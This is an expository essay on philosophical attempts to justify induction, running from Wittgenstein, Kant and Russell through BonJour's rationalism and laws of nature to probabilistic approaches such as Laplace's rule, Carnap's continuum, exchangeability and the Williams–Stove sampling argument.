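Other philosophers agree that induction needs no argument but do not think its reliability justifies it. In *On Certainty*, a set of notes written shortly before his death in 1951 and published in 1969, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the things we never doubt to the hinges on which a door turns, because we can question some things only if we leave others unquestioned. One of his examples was Lavoisier, who concluded from his experiments what happens when things burn and did not add that it might happen differently another time. Wittgenstein thought Lavoisier had not inferred from evidence that it would happen the same way, but had learned as a child a picture of the world within which he could look for evidence. Wittgenstein also remarked that a squirrel does not infer by induction that it will need stores next winter, and that we do not need a law of induction to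 justify our predictions either.

This describes a laboratory well, but it does not show that the things we leave unquestioned are true, and some of them turn out to be false. For example, Wittgenstein wrote that we all believe it is impossible to get to the moon, but the first people landed there in the year his notes were published.

In a 2004 paper, the British philosopher Crispin Wright developed the idea into a theory of entitlement. A chemist who measures a metal's melting point presupposes that her samples behave like the rest of the metal. Wright argued that we are entitled to trust a presupposition of our inquiries if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to support it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. We do not have to earn this entitlement by collecting evidence or by being right, so the chemist and her unlucky double would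 both have it.

Wright himself discussed the worry that if we merely trust that nature is uniform, everything we infer with the help of this trust is only as secure as the trust. "Grue" is also a problem here. People who project it presuppose that emeralds will stay grue. Before *t* they have no evidence against this unless they already expect green things to stay green, and our own presupposition is just as hard to support as theirs. By Wright's conditions, they seem entitled to their presupposition.

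The American philosopher Hartry Field understood this entitlement differently. In an essay of 2000 he called a rule default reasonable if we can reasonably use it without first having evidence or argument for it, and he thought that good inductive rules were like this. He denied that some further fact about the rules makes them reasonable. In his view, to call a rule reasonable is to evaluate it, and we value rules partly because we expect them to lead us to truths. Field can therefore call it unreasonable to project "grue", but only by his own standards, and people who project "grue" could call him unreasonable by theirs. He was willing to call default reasonable rules a priori, at least in a weak sense, because we may use them before we have evidence for them, but he did not think that this required any insight into what the world is like.

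## Can reason alone show that induction is trustworthy?

Field thought we could reasonably use inductive rules without any insight into what the world is like. Rationalists think we do have some such insight. They hold that we can know, just by thinking, that events follow an order, or at least that a pattern in what we have observed makes a similar pattern probable in what we have not.

### The house and the ship

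Kant agreed with Hume that neither logic nor observation can show that every event has a cause. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that we can still know this a priori, because we could not have experience without causal order. He used "experience" to mean knowledge of objects and events that we can tell apart from our own changing perceptions, not just a stream of sensations.

Kant compared looking at a house with watching a ship. Someone looking over a house may see the roof before the ground floor, but she could have started at the bottom, and she doesn't think the roof existed first. When she watches a ship drift downstream, she has to see it upstream first. In both cases she has one perception after another, and she cannot perceive time itself to check when things happened. Kant concluded that she can recognise the ship's movement as an event only by supposing that a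 rule fixes the order of its stages. He applied the same reasoning to any event that anyone could experience, and concluded that every such event follows from something earlier according to a rule.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1966 that this conclusion does not follow. If the ship moved downstream while she watched, she had to see its positions in that order, but this doesn't mean the ship had to move downstream. Kant's defenders have offered other versions of the argument, and philosophers still dispute it.

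BonJour objects instead that Kant, by claiming his principle only for the world as we experience it, concedes that the sceptic is right about reality and offers "a pale substitute for the knowledge thus abandoned". Mosser (1999), in *BonJour, Kant, and the A Priori*, replies that BonJour takes Kant to believe in two sets of objects, those that appear to us and those hidden behind them. On the reading Mosser prefers, there is one set of objects, which we can consider either as we experience them or apart from how we experience them, and scientists study them only in the first way. If that is right, a chemist loses nothing by Kant's restriction, because she only wants to know about bismuth that someone could heat and observe.

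But she could not learn much about bismuth from Kant's principle either. Salmon points out that it implies only that each event has some cause, which doesn't help us find the cause. In every American election, someone finds a precinct, say in Maryland, that has always voted for the winning presidential candidate. We call this a coincidence and don't rely on it, but we confidently expect a brick thrown at a window to break it. A person could accept Kant's principle and still trust the precinct and not the brick. A stronger principle, that every regularity we have observed will continue, would let her predict what will happen, but it is false.

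Kant knew that people have to discover particular laws by experience. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) he added that investigators must assume these laws form a system simple enough for us to understand. He presented this as a rule we give ourselves for studying nature, not as something we know about nature. The chemist has to follow the rule if she is to learn anything, but it does not guarantee that she will succeed. His main argument is similarly limited, because it could show at most that there will be causal order for as long as anyone has experience. It could not show that anyone will have experience next week.

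### Russell's choice

Russell looked for a principle that applies directly to observed patterns. In *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he considered cases in which people have found things of one sort, A, together with things of another sort, B, and have never found an A without a B. His principle of induction has two parts:

1. The more such cases there are, the more probable it is that the next A will also come with a B.
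2. With enough cases, this probability comes as close to certainty as we like.

He added a matching pair for the general law that every A comes with a B. The law is less probable than the single prediction, because the next A could come with a B even if a later A did not.

Russell argued that experience can neither refute nor support the principle of induction. It can't refute the principle because improbable things do happen. Someone who has seen many white swans, and no others, may be right to think it probable that all swans are white, even though some are black. Experience can't support the principle either, because it only shows that "past futures", times that were once in the future, resembled the past. It doesn't show that "future futures" will. Instinct is no more reliable, since a chicken learns to expect food from the man who feeds it every day and is wrong on the day he wrings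 its neck.

Russell concluded that we must either accept the principle "on the ground of its intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for our expectations about the future. If we gave up that justification, we would have no reason to think that we would fall if we stepped off a roof, but our need for the principle is no evidence that it is true. To accept it on Russell's ground, we must be able to see that it is true by considering it. As Sankey explains in *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, Russell ranked it elsewhere in the book with the laws of logic, as something we know a priori and cannot prove, although he admitted that it was less self-evident than some of the others.

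Sankey objects that this depends on what "probable" means. If it refers to how strongly people believe something, we may know by introspection that we grow more confident as we see more cases, but our confidence does not affect what the next A will be like. If it refers to how often things happen, the principle is a factual claim that observed frequencies match overall frequencies, and Sankey thinks we could not know this by thought alone. Russell's principle makes more sense if "probable" refers to how strongly the evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. Sankey considers a version of this, in terms of rational belief, and replies that nobody has shown how such support bears on whether the next A will be a B. A rationalist will say that evidence in favour of a claim just is a reason to expect it to be true. The two sides then still disagree about whether we can recognise such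 reasons a priori, which was the original dispute.

Goodman's riddle creates a more definite problem, because Russell's principle is false as he stated it. Once we have seen enough green emeralds, the principle makes it nearly certain that the first one anyone examines after *t* will be green. But if we let B be grue things, it also makes it nearly certain that the same emerald will be blue. Russell found his principle evident, but he must have been thinking only of ordinary predicates, and we can't tell from the principle which predicates are ordinary.

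### Five postulates

Russell later saw this problem. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he pointed out that for any set of observed As we can make up a class that includes all of them and leaves out the next one. If B could be any class, induction would often give false conclusions. He decided that science needs more specific assumptions, which he called postulates. Bradie's *The Development of Russell's Structural Postulates* traces them to Russell's long attempt, beginning in 1914, to show how we know about the external world. Russell gradually realised that he could not do this as a pure empiricist.

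There were five postulates. In simplified form, they are:

- Quasi-permanence: when something happens, something very similar often happens nearby at about the same time. This is why we can speak of lasting things, such as a table.
- Separable causal lines: we can often follow one chain of events, such as the path of a ball, and infer its other stages without knowing about everything else in the universe.
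- Continuity: when distant events are causally connected, there are usually intermediate links.
- Common origin: when many similar patterns occur around a centre, they usually come from an event at the centre. If everyone in a hall hears the same sentence, somebody probably spoke it.
- Analogy: if we have reason to think that As cause Bs whenever we can check for both, then a B probably accompanies an A when we can't check for the B. Russell relied on this to infer that other people have thoughts and feelings.

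These principles are more informative to a scientist than "the future will resemble the past", but Russell did not claim to know by reason that they were true. He thought we know them in much the way an animal knows what to expect, through habits that suit its surroundings. His view was now closer to reliabilism than to the rationalism he had held in 1912.

Anyone can postulate what they need. Russell himself wrote in 1919, about certain definitions of numbers, that the advantages of postulating what we want are "the same as the advantages of theft over honest toil". Salmon thought it intolerable to say that science is ultimately a matter of faith, because a biologist's acceptance of evolution would then have no more rational foundation than a fundamentalist's rejection of it. This complaint applies to Russell's postulates unless he can give some reason for choosing them over others. He can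 reply that he chose them by working out what scientists must assume for their conclusions to be justified. But this helps only if we already think that their conclusions are justified.

### BonJour's two steps

BonJour revived the stronger kind of rationalism in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). In its chapter *The justification of induction*, he explains why he had to deal with Hume's problem. If we had a priori justification only for claims such as "nothing is red and green all over", empiricists would be wrong, but their mistake would have little effect on what we know.

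BonJour claimed that we can know a priori what is probable given a certain sort of evidence. He did not try to show that nature must be orderly. *Bonjour's A Priori Justification of Induction* describes this evidence. Some proportion *m*/*n* of the observed As have been Bs, the observers have suitably varied the surrounding circumstances, and the proportion has settled at *m*/*n* over time. From this he wanted to conclude that about *m*/*n* of all As are Bs.

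Suppose different people toss a coin 1,000 times, on different days and in different places, and it comes up heads 700 times, with the proportion settling near 0.7. BonJour first argues that this result very probably has some explanation other than chance. A fair coin would land heads 700 or more times in fewer than one in a trillion trillion runs of 1,000 tosses. He then argues that the best explanation is the straightforward one, that the coin has a real and lasting tendency to land heads about seven times in ten.

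Another explanation might be that the coin favours heads only when and where people have happened to toss it. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence that they always tossed it at those times and places, especially if they varied the circumstances widely. BonJour set aside cases in which observing something changes it. He thought that anyone who considers the two steps carefully can see that both are correct. If so, we have an a priori reason to think that the conclusion of a good induction is probable, even though, as Hume pointed out, we can imagine it being false.

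The first step is less secure than it looks because it depends on how probable we thought the alternatives to chance were beforehand. A fair coin is exactly as likely to give 1,000 heads in a row as any other particular sequence of 1,000 results. A long run of heads counts against chance because a biased coin would produce it far more often, and because we think some coins are biased. If we were certain that only chance determined how coins land, no run of heads would change our minds. Other philosophers have tried to calculate these prior probabilities.

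BonJour himself explained "likely" in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. He granted that there are chaotic worlds in which people get stable proportions by luck, but thought they were rare among possible worlds. It isn't clear what "rare" means, because there are infinitely many worlds of each kind. Multiples of ten seem rare among the whole numbers, but we can list the numbers so that every second one is a multiple of ten (1, 10, 2, 20, 3, 30 and so on forever). To say that such worlds are rare, we need a way of arranging or weighting the worlds, and a sceptic could choose a different one.

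Critics have not been persuaded by BonJour's defence of induction. Brueckner (2001), in *BonJour's a priori justification of induction*, judged that it rests on several controversial assumptions. *Can rationalist abductivism solve the problem of induction?* defends BonJour's claims about probability against many of the objections, but concludes that they remain deeply problematic.

### Laws that make things happen

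BonJour's second step depends on what a regularity is. On a view usually credited to Hume, a law of nature is only a pattern in what happens, so "all bismuth melts at 271 °C" amounts to "the observed bismuth melts at 271 °C and so does the rest". Neither half explains the chemist's readings, because the first only repeats them and the second is about other pieces of metal. BonJour therefore thought the explanation had to be something in the world that produces the pattern.

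Armstrong had already argued this way in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983). He held that a law is a relation between properties. If being bismuth necessitates melting at 271 °C, then any piece of bismuth, observed or not, has to melt at that temperature. On this view, we first infer the law because it best explains why every sample so far has melted at 271 °C, and then deduce from it that other samples will too. Armstrong thought that anyone who took laws to be mere patterns could not make the first inference and would end up a sceptic about induction.

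The British philosopher John Foster also thought of induction as an inference to a law followed by a deduction. In *The Divine Lawmaker* (2004) he imagined a coin-tossing machine that gives 100 heads in a row. If we know the machine is fair, we should not expect another head. If we don't know this, we should infer that the machine is biased and then deduce that the next toss will probably be heads too. Foster took this to show that we rely on what explains a pattern rather than simply extending it. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks how we learned that the machine was fair, since that may have required an induction.

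Armstrong and Foster agreed that laws are necessary only in a limited sense, because the same properties could have obeyed different laws. Armstrong accepted that the properties just happen to be related in this way. Foster found such a necessity mysterious unless someone imposed it, and argued that God did. He therefore thought that a full solution to the problem of induction requires God, which is a large assumption to make in order to justify ordinary scientific predictions.

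The Australian philosopher Brian Ellis made the connection stronger. He held that electrons repel each other by their nature, so nothing that failed to do so could be an electron. But this shifts the problem to whether the particles in tomorrow's experiment, which seem just like today's, are electrons in Ellis's sense. The problem shifted in the same way when we tried to make the chemist's law true by definition.

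### "So far"

Even if necessities exist, they might not last. Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, grants for the sake of argument that they would be the best explanation of a regularity that held at all times. But the chemist does not yet know that bismuth melts at 271 °C at all times. She knows only that it has done so up to now, and there are two explanations she could give:

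- Being bismuth necessitates melting at 271 °C, at all times.
- Being bismuth has necessitated melting at 271 °C so far.

Both explain her readings, but only the first implies anything about the thirteenth sample. Unless she has a reason to prefer the first, she can get from "so far" to "at all times" only by induction, which is what Armstrong was trying to justify.

Armstrong argued that two properties can't be necessarily connected at one time and unconnected at another, because a property such as being bismuth is exactly the same wherever and whenever it occurs. Beebee replies with a story in which God glues two properties together and removes the glue a few billion years later. Armstrong admitted that the properties might never have been connected, so it is hard to see why they could not stop being connected. Psillos (2017) makes the same point in *Induction and Natural Necessities*,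 saying that a necessary connection might have a "best before" date. The properties would stay the same, and only the relation between them would change.

Foster allowed that a law could be limited in time, but he thought such a law would be a worse explanation and "inherently more puzzling" than one that always holds. We would want to know why one moment rather than any other should make such a difference to how the universe works, and there would be no answer.

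Beebee gives two answers. The first is that "so far" does not commit the chemist to any special moment, because it leaves open whether the connection will ever end. Similarly, "their striker has been injured" is a good explanation of why Liverpool have failed to score against weak teams this season, even though it leaves open when he will be back. The second is that a time-limited law puzzles us because we expect laws to last, an expectation the sceptic has asked us to justify. Without it, we might just as well ask why a law should hold for ever.

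Her first answer shows that the chemist could stop at "so far" and still have explained her readings, but not that the connection is as likely to end as to continue. The timeless law's rivals are laws that end at some particular time, not "so far", which is true if the timeless law is true. Many people would agree with Foster that any one of these rivals is less believable than a law that never ends. But a law could end at any of very many times, so even if the timeless law is more probable than each rival, it might be less probable than all of them together.

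Beebee's second answer is harder to avoid. Foster's preference for laws without dates is the same preference that leads us to expect green emeralds and not grue ones. If we can see a priori that such laws are more likely to be true, the rationalist is right, but Foster says only that he finds the alternatives puzzling. Necessities don't help, because someone who trusted the preference could use it to favour lasting patterns over temporary ones without believing in necessities, and someone who distrusts it will not accept that the necessities last.

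### Is inferring an explanation already induction?

BonJour, Armstrong and Foster all use inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should infer whatever would best explain our evidence. This rule is ampliative, because the best explanation we can think of may be false. Henderson notes that some philosophers regard induction as a special case of this rule, and she has argued that the two may be different descriptions of the same reasoning. If either view is right, using the rule to justify induction is circular.

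A rationalist can accept that induction and the rule about explanations are closely related and still deny that the argument is circular, provided that the rule is justified a priori. But the rationalist then can't defend the rule by its record, because that would rely on induction again. Armstrong argued that nobody counts as rational without using the rule, and that if using it isn't rational, it is hard to see what would be. This fairly expresses how basic the rule seems to us, but Hume's critics could have said the same about induction from the start, without appealing to laws.

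### Particular experiences and general principles

BonJour also argued that empiricists cannot do without a priori principles, whatever one thinks of his own account of induction. We see this loaf and that lump of metal. To reach any conclusion about what we have not seen, we need a principle of inference, and he thought that experience could never justify one. Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

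1. We experience only particular objects.
2. An experience can directly justify only those beliefs that say no more than the experience itself contains.
3. Principles of inference are general.
4. So no experience can directly justify a principle of inference.

If BonJour is right, we must either accept a priori principles or conclude that we know nothing beyond what we have directly experienced.

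Casullo replies that rationalists face the same difficulty. If an experience cannot justify a belief that goes beyond its content, then presumably an act of rational insight can't either. Rationalists answer that in thought we grasp properties themselves, such as redness, not only particular red things, so our insights can be general from the start. BonJour suggested that we can do this because a thought about triangles has the property of being triangular as a component, although the thought is not itself triangular.

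Casullo argues that this explains, at best, how a thought can be about triangular things. If thinking about particular triangles is enough to justify a general belief, rationalists need to explain why seeing particular triangles is not. If it isn't enough, they still need to explain how anyone grasps triangularity itself. Casullo makes a similar point about BonJour's objection that Quine cannot say why simple, coherent sets of beliefs are likely to be true. When critics ask BonJour why rational insights are likely to be true, he replies that they are refusing to take insight seriously, but Quine's followers could give the same reply about coherence.

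Casullo seems right that the generality of principles does not favour rationalism, but an empiricist who answers BonJour in this way has yet to answer Hume, whose argument never depended on generality. The next loaf of bread is as particular as the last one, and experience of the last one still doesn't include it. Grasping properties wouldn't help a rationalist much either. We may see that nothing can be red and green all over by thinking about those colours, but nobody can find the melting point of bismuth by thinking about what bismuth and melting are. BonJour needs an insight into how evidence supports conclusions, and his critics say they have no such insight.

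Casullo recommends that rationalists look for empirical evidence for a priori justification. Psychologists might find, for instance, that when people claim to see that something must be true, they are usually right. Such a finding could be useful in mathematics, but it would not help justify induction, because we would need induction to conclude from it that people's next insight will probably be right too.

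### Is the law legal?

In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), Strawson argued that induction is reasonable by definition, so we need no insight into the world to show that it is. To be reasonable is, among other things, to believe a claim as strongly as the evidence supports it. And part of what we mean by strong evidence for a generalization is that people have found many instances of it in varied circumstances. So "it is reasonable to rely on induction" is analytic, and an empiricist can accept that we know it a priori.

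He compared the problem of induction to a confusion about the law. We can consult the law to find out whether it is legal to park on a certain street, but it makes no sense to ask whether the law as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to consult. In the same way, we can judge whether a doctor's conclusion is reasonable by checking how well her evidence supports it, but we have no standard for judging whether induction as a whole is reasonable.

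The comparison also shows what is missing. People who know that something is legal can still ask whether the law is a good one, and people who know that induction counts as "reasonable" can still ask whether it will lead them to the truth. Salmon made this objection to views like Strawson's by comparing three rules. Suppose a die has shown a two in 200 of 600 throws, and we want to know how often it will do so in the long run:

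| Rule | Long-run forecast for twos | How the 600 throws affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Expect the proportion observed so far | 1/3 | They support it |
| Give each of the six sides an equal share, whatever has happened | 1/6 | They are irrelevant |
| Expect the opposite of the proportion observed so far | 2/3 | They support it |

The rules differ on what the throws are evidence for. People who followed the third rule could define "evidence" and "reasonable" to suit it, and "expecting 2/3 is reasonable" would then be analytic in their language. Salmon concluded that "evidence" can mean either whatever our usual rules count as evidence or whatever we ought to base our beliefs on. Strawson's argument works for the first meaning, but the sceptic was asking about the second.

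Strawson distinguished being reasonable from being right. He held that induction is reasonable by definition, but that its future success is a contingent matter, which no definition could guarantee. He thought that once we separate the two, no problem remains. But the chemist wants to be reasonable because she expects reasonable people to be right more often about things like the next sample of bismuth. If her prediction is reasonable merely because of what the word "reasonable" means, she learns nothing about the metal from knowing that the prediction is reasonable.

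## Can probability theory supply the missing step?

Nobody can prove that the next loaf will nourish us, but Hume's argument leaves open whether someone could prove that it *probably* will. Probability theory looks like the right tool because it is a branch of mathematics, which most empiricists accept as analytic. If we could use it to derive, from the loaves we have eaten, a high probability that the next one will nourish us, science could go beyond observation without any synthetic a priori principle.

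When Hume wrote, mathematicians mostly used probability to work out what to expect from a known cause. If we know that 60 per cent of the balls in an urn are white, for instance, and we put the first ball back before drawing again, the probability of drawing two white balls is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Induction goes the other way, because we have seen the draws and want to know about the urn. The English minister Thomas Bayes showed how to reason in this direction in an essay published in 1764, after his death. Henderson notes that he may have written it in response to Hume's *Enquiry*.

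### A hundred white balls

Imagine an urn that holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion. We draw a ball, note its colour, put it back, shake the urn and draw again. If the proportion of white balls is *x*, the probability of getting exactly *n* white balls in *N* draws is

(number of possible orders) × *x*ⁿ × (1 − *x*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

because each white draw has probability *x* and each of the *N* − *n* black draws has probability 1 − *x*. To reason back from the draws to *x*, we also need a prior for each possible value of *x*. Bayes, and later the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treated all values from 0 to 1 as equally probable. On this prior, after *n* white balls in *N* draws, the probability that the next ball is white is

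(*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 90 white balls in 100 draws it gives 91/102, or about 0.89. After 100 white balls in 100 draws it gives 101/102, or about 0.99.

The second result has a short proof. If the proportion of white balls is *x*, the probability of *N* white balls in a row is *x*ᴺ, and the average of *x*ᴺ over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*N* + 1). So the probability of 100 white balls in a row is 1/101, and of 101 in a row, 1/102. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of another white ball after 100, which is 101/102.

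If the chemist treats her samples of bismuth like balls from the urn, her twelve matching readings give a probability of 13/14 that the thirteenth sample will also melt at 271 °C. This is the kind of conclusion we were looking for, since the sample might still melt at a different temperature but probably will not.

The rule gives much less support to her general law. By the same reasoning, the probability that the next twelve samples will all match is 13/25, and the probability that the next million will is only 13 in 1,000,013. The probability that every sample in an endless supply will match is zero, however many she has tested. This is because Laplace's prior spreads her credence evenly over infinitely many proportions, so each one, including exactly 100 per cent, has a probability of zero. To become confident of the law, she must start with a credence above zero that bismuth is perfectly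 uniform.

### The same draws with a different prior

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), Huemer compares Laplace's prior with another that seems just as even-handed. Instead of treating every proportion as equally probable, we could treat every possible sequence of colours as equally probable. Three draws can turn out in eight ways:

| Result of three draws | Probability if all sequences are equally probable | Probability if all proportions are equally probable |
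|---|---|---|
| White, white, white | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two white and one black, in a particular order | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One white and two black, in a particular order | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Black, black, black | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The last column follows because Laplace's prior makes every *number* of white balls in the sample equally probable, a feature Bayes used to defend it. The four possible numbers (0, 1, 2 and 3) have a probability of 1/4 each. Two white balls can come in three orders, so each order gets a third of 1/4.

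Suppose the first two balls are white. The full sequence is then either white-white-white or white-white-black. If all sequences are equally probable, each of these has a prior probability of 1/8, so the probability of a third white ball is 1/2. On Laplace's prior, their probabilities are 1/4 and 1/12, so a third white ball is three times as probable as a black one, and its probability is 3/4.

More draws make no difference to someone who starts by giving equal probability to every colour sequence of a given length. Her probability for 100 white balls in a row is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, and for 101 it is (1/2)¹⁰¹. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next ball is white after 100 white balls, which is 1/2. She gives the same probability after any number of draws, whatever their colours.

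She treats the urn like a coin she knows to be fair. She breaks no rule of probability, and she updates her credences by conditionalisation, as Laplace does. Huemer lists Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Maynard Keynes among those who endorsed her prior, so it isn't something sceptics invented to make trouble. If we think she should learn from the white balls, we have to criticise her prior on grounds other than her arithmetic.

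### Carnap's continuum

The German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to find the right prior by logic. He rejected the equal-sequences prior because nobody who adopts it can learn from experience. By 1952 he had a whole family of alternatives. Suppose that each observation can be of *t* different types, and that *N*ᵢ of the *N* observations so far have been of type *i*. The probability that the next one will be of type *i* is then

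(*N*ᵢ + *k*) / (*N* + *kt*)

where *k* is a positive number that we have to choose. For two colours, *k* = 1 gives Laplace's rule. In effect, *k* is the number of imaginary balls of each colour that we count before we start. The larger it is, the less the real draws matter:

| Value of *k* | Probability of white before any draws | After 100 white balls in 100 draws | After 10,000 white balls in 10,000 draws |
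|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 101/102 (0.990) | 10,001/10,002 (0.9999) |
| 100 | 1/2 | 200/300 (0.667) | 10,100/10,200 (0.990) |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,000,100/2,000,100 (0.500025) | 1,010,000/2,010,000 (0.502) |

Someone who sets *k* to 100 needs to see 10,000 white balls to become as confident as someone who sets *k* to 1 is after seeing 100. Given enough draws, people with different values of *k* will come to agree. But for any number of draws, someone could follow Carnap's formula with a *k* so large that her estimate has barely moved from 1/2.

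Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, shows how little guidance this gives. Suppose 17 per cent of a random sample of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and we want to know the probability that Cheesewright, who is 21, will develop one. The answer can be anywhere between 0.17 and 0.5, depending on the value of *k*.

Another difficulty is that Carnap originally wanted to derive probabilities from the structure of a language, without regard to what its words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* calls this attempt a failure and uses Goodman's riddle to explain why. If we enter "green" as one of the types in Carnap's formula, the examined emeralds support the prediction that future emeralds will be green, but if we enter "grue" instead, they equally support the prediction that future emeralds will be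 blue.

### Does the order matter?

Laplace's calculation works for an urn because its contents stay the same and we shake it between draws. We need a reason to treat observations of melting points or loaves like draws from an urn. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a condition under which we may do so.

De Finetti called observations exchangeable for a person if their order doesn't affect how probable she thinks they are. In the table of three draws, for example, white-white-black has the same probability as black-white-white. He proved that if someone treats an endless series of observations as exchangeable, her probabilities are exactly those of a person who is drawing from an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls and has some prior for that proportion. She doesn't have to believe such an urn exists.

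Exchangeability does not guarantee that she will learn anything from the draws. The equal-sequences prior is also exchangeable, and in de Finetti's terms it is the prior of someone already certain that exactly half the balls are white. To learn, she must also spread her prior over different proportions.

Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural way to make Hume's supposition about past and future precise. Someone who suspects that the balls will be white through the hundredth draw and black after that will think a hundred white balls followed by a hundred black ones more probable than the same balls in a jumbled order. Anyone who treats the draws as exchangeable must give both sequences the same probability, and so cannot give special weight to a change at the hundredth draw. Treating the draws as exchangeable therefore assumes a form of the Uniformity Principle, and de Finetti's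 theorem shows what follows from that assumption.

We often have good reason not to assume exchangeability. A wet day is more likely after a wet day than after a dry one, so the order of wet and dry days matters. Williamson, following the philosopher of science Donald Gillies, argues that exchangeability is usually appropriate only when we already believe that the outcomes are objectively independent, as coin tosses are. If he is right, we can't use exchangeability to justify induction in general.

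We also have to decide which predicates to treat this way. Suppose we treat an endless series of emeralds as exchangeable with respect to both "green" and "grue", and we examine endlessly many before *t* and endlessly many after. The proportion of green emeralds must then be the same before and after *t*, and so must the proportion of grue ones. But an emerald examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue, so both proportions can stay the same only if exactly half the emeralds are green. Someone who is certain of that in advance will learn nothing from the emeralds she examines. So we can learn about their colour only if we treat the two words differently, which agrees with what Titelbaum proved about evidence in general.

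### Cubes, journeys and laws

Laplace defended his prior with what philosophers now call the principle of indifference. According to this principle, if we have no reason to favour one possibility over another, we should give them equal probabilities. Huemer thinks the principle is close to analytic, because having more reason to believe one thing than another just is having a reason to favour it. If so, even an empiricist could accept it.

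The trouble is that we can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example, which *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus* discusses, is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. We know nothing else about the factory and want to know how probable it is that the next cube will have a side of at most 1 centimetre:

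| What we treat as equally probable | Full range | Range for a side of at most 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, and we know no more about their lengths than about their volumes. The two priors for the urn conflict for the same reason. Laplace treats every proportion as equally likely, while his opponent treats every sequence as equally likely.

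Huemer proposes to settle such conflicts by asking which possibilities explain which. Suppose Sue took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If we treat all durations in that range as equally likely, the probability that she took at most an hour and a half is 1/2. If we instead treat all speeds as equally likely, it is 2/3, because taking at most an hour and a half means averaging at least 66⅔ miles per hour. Huemer prefers 2/3, because Sue's speed explains how long she took, and not the other way round.

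Huemer then applies this to a physical process with two possible outcomes. If the process has an objective chance of producing each outcome, the chance explains the sequence of outcomes we observe. So we should be indifferent between the possible values of the chance, which gives Laplace's rule. Huemer notes that this result depends on what laws of nature are. If laws are only patterns in particular events, the events explain the laws, and we should be indifferent between sequences of events. We would then never learn anything from experience, and Huemer takes this as a reason to believe in laws that govern what happens, as Armstrong and Foster did.

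Huemer's proposal gives a principled way to choose between some priors, but it doesn't always favour induction. He also holds that the features of a thing's parts explain the features of the whole, so in a real urn the colours of the individual balls explain the proportion of white ones. By his rule, unless we know of something that explains the colours, we should treat every way of colouring the balls as equally probable. If we then drew balls without putting them back, the probability that the next one is white would stay at 1/2.

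Huemer's calculation assumes that a process's objective chance stays the same on every occasion. A chance that changed at *t* would explain the observed outcomes equally well. Beebee made the same objection to Armstrong's laws, which might have held only until now. Huemer sets "grue-like" predicates aside at the start. He is entitled to do this if he only wants to answer someone who doubts every induction, but his argument then can't justify setting them aside.

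### Most samples match

Donald Williams claimed in *The Ground of Induction* (1947) that we can justify induction without choosing a prior. Stove improved the argument in 1986, and Campbell and Franklin defend it in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (2004).

If we know that 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and we know nothing else relevant, we should be 99 per cent confident that the next ball we draw will be red. Mathematically, whatever proportion of the world's ravens are black, the great majority of possible groups of 1,000 ravens contain close to that proportion of black ravens. Taking a sample of 1,000 ravens is therefore like drawing a ball from a barrel in which nearly every ball is red. Our sample probably matches the population, so if 95 per cent of the ravens in it are black, then probably about 95 per cent of all ravens are.

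Larger samples tend to match the population even more closely. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* reports that at least 99 per cent of samples of 250,000 come within one percentage point of the true proportion, however large the population is.

Many critics replied that we need to know that our sample is random. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many ravens are not black and live in remote places where they are hard to spot. Most possible samples would still match the population, but the ones we were likely to collect would not.

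Campbell and Franklin answer that we only need to have no reason to think our sample is unrepresentative. Suppose a dog picks a ball from the barrel for us. If we know that someone has trained it to avoid red balls, we should not expect a red one. But the mere possibility of such training should not worry us, because someone could equally well have trained the dog to avoid another colour. They add that the critics rely on the same kind of reasoning. A critic trusts a random sample because most random samples match their populations, though she can't be certain that hers does.

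This is a good answer to the demand for randomness. Scientists randomise when they have reason to suspect a particular bias, such as more fertile soil on one side of a field, and they ignore the colour of the seed packets. But the argument has another gap, which does not depend on how we collected the sample.

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes an urn with 999 white balls in one compartment and a single black ball in the other. Almost every ball is white, but if we know we are reaching into the second compartment, we should expect a black one. What holds for most balls need not be probable for a particular ball once we know more about it. Similarly, we know more about our sample of ravens once we have seen their colours.

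The colours we draw can greatly change the probability that our sample matches the population. Suppose a warehouse contains 10,000 barrels. In 9,999 of them half the balls are white, and in the other one all of them are. We pick a barrel at random and draw ten balls, putting each one back. A sample matches if its proportion of white balls is within 40 percentage points of the barrel's. Whichever barrel we picked, at least 99.8 per cent of the samples we could draw from it match. But suppose all ten of our balls are white. The prior odds that we picked the all-white barrel were 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is 1,024, because the all-white barrel always gives ten white balls, while a half-white barrel does so with probability 1 in 1,024. The posterior odds are 1,024 to 9,999, so the probability that our sample matches its barrel is only about 9 per cent.

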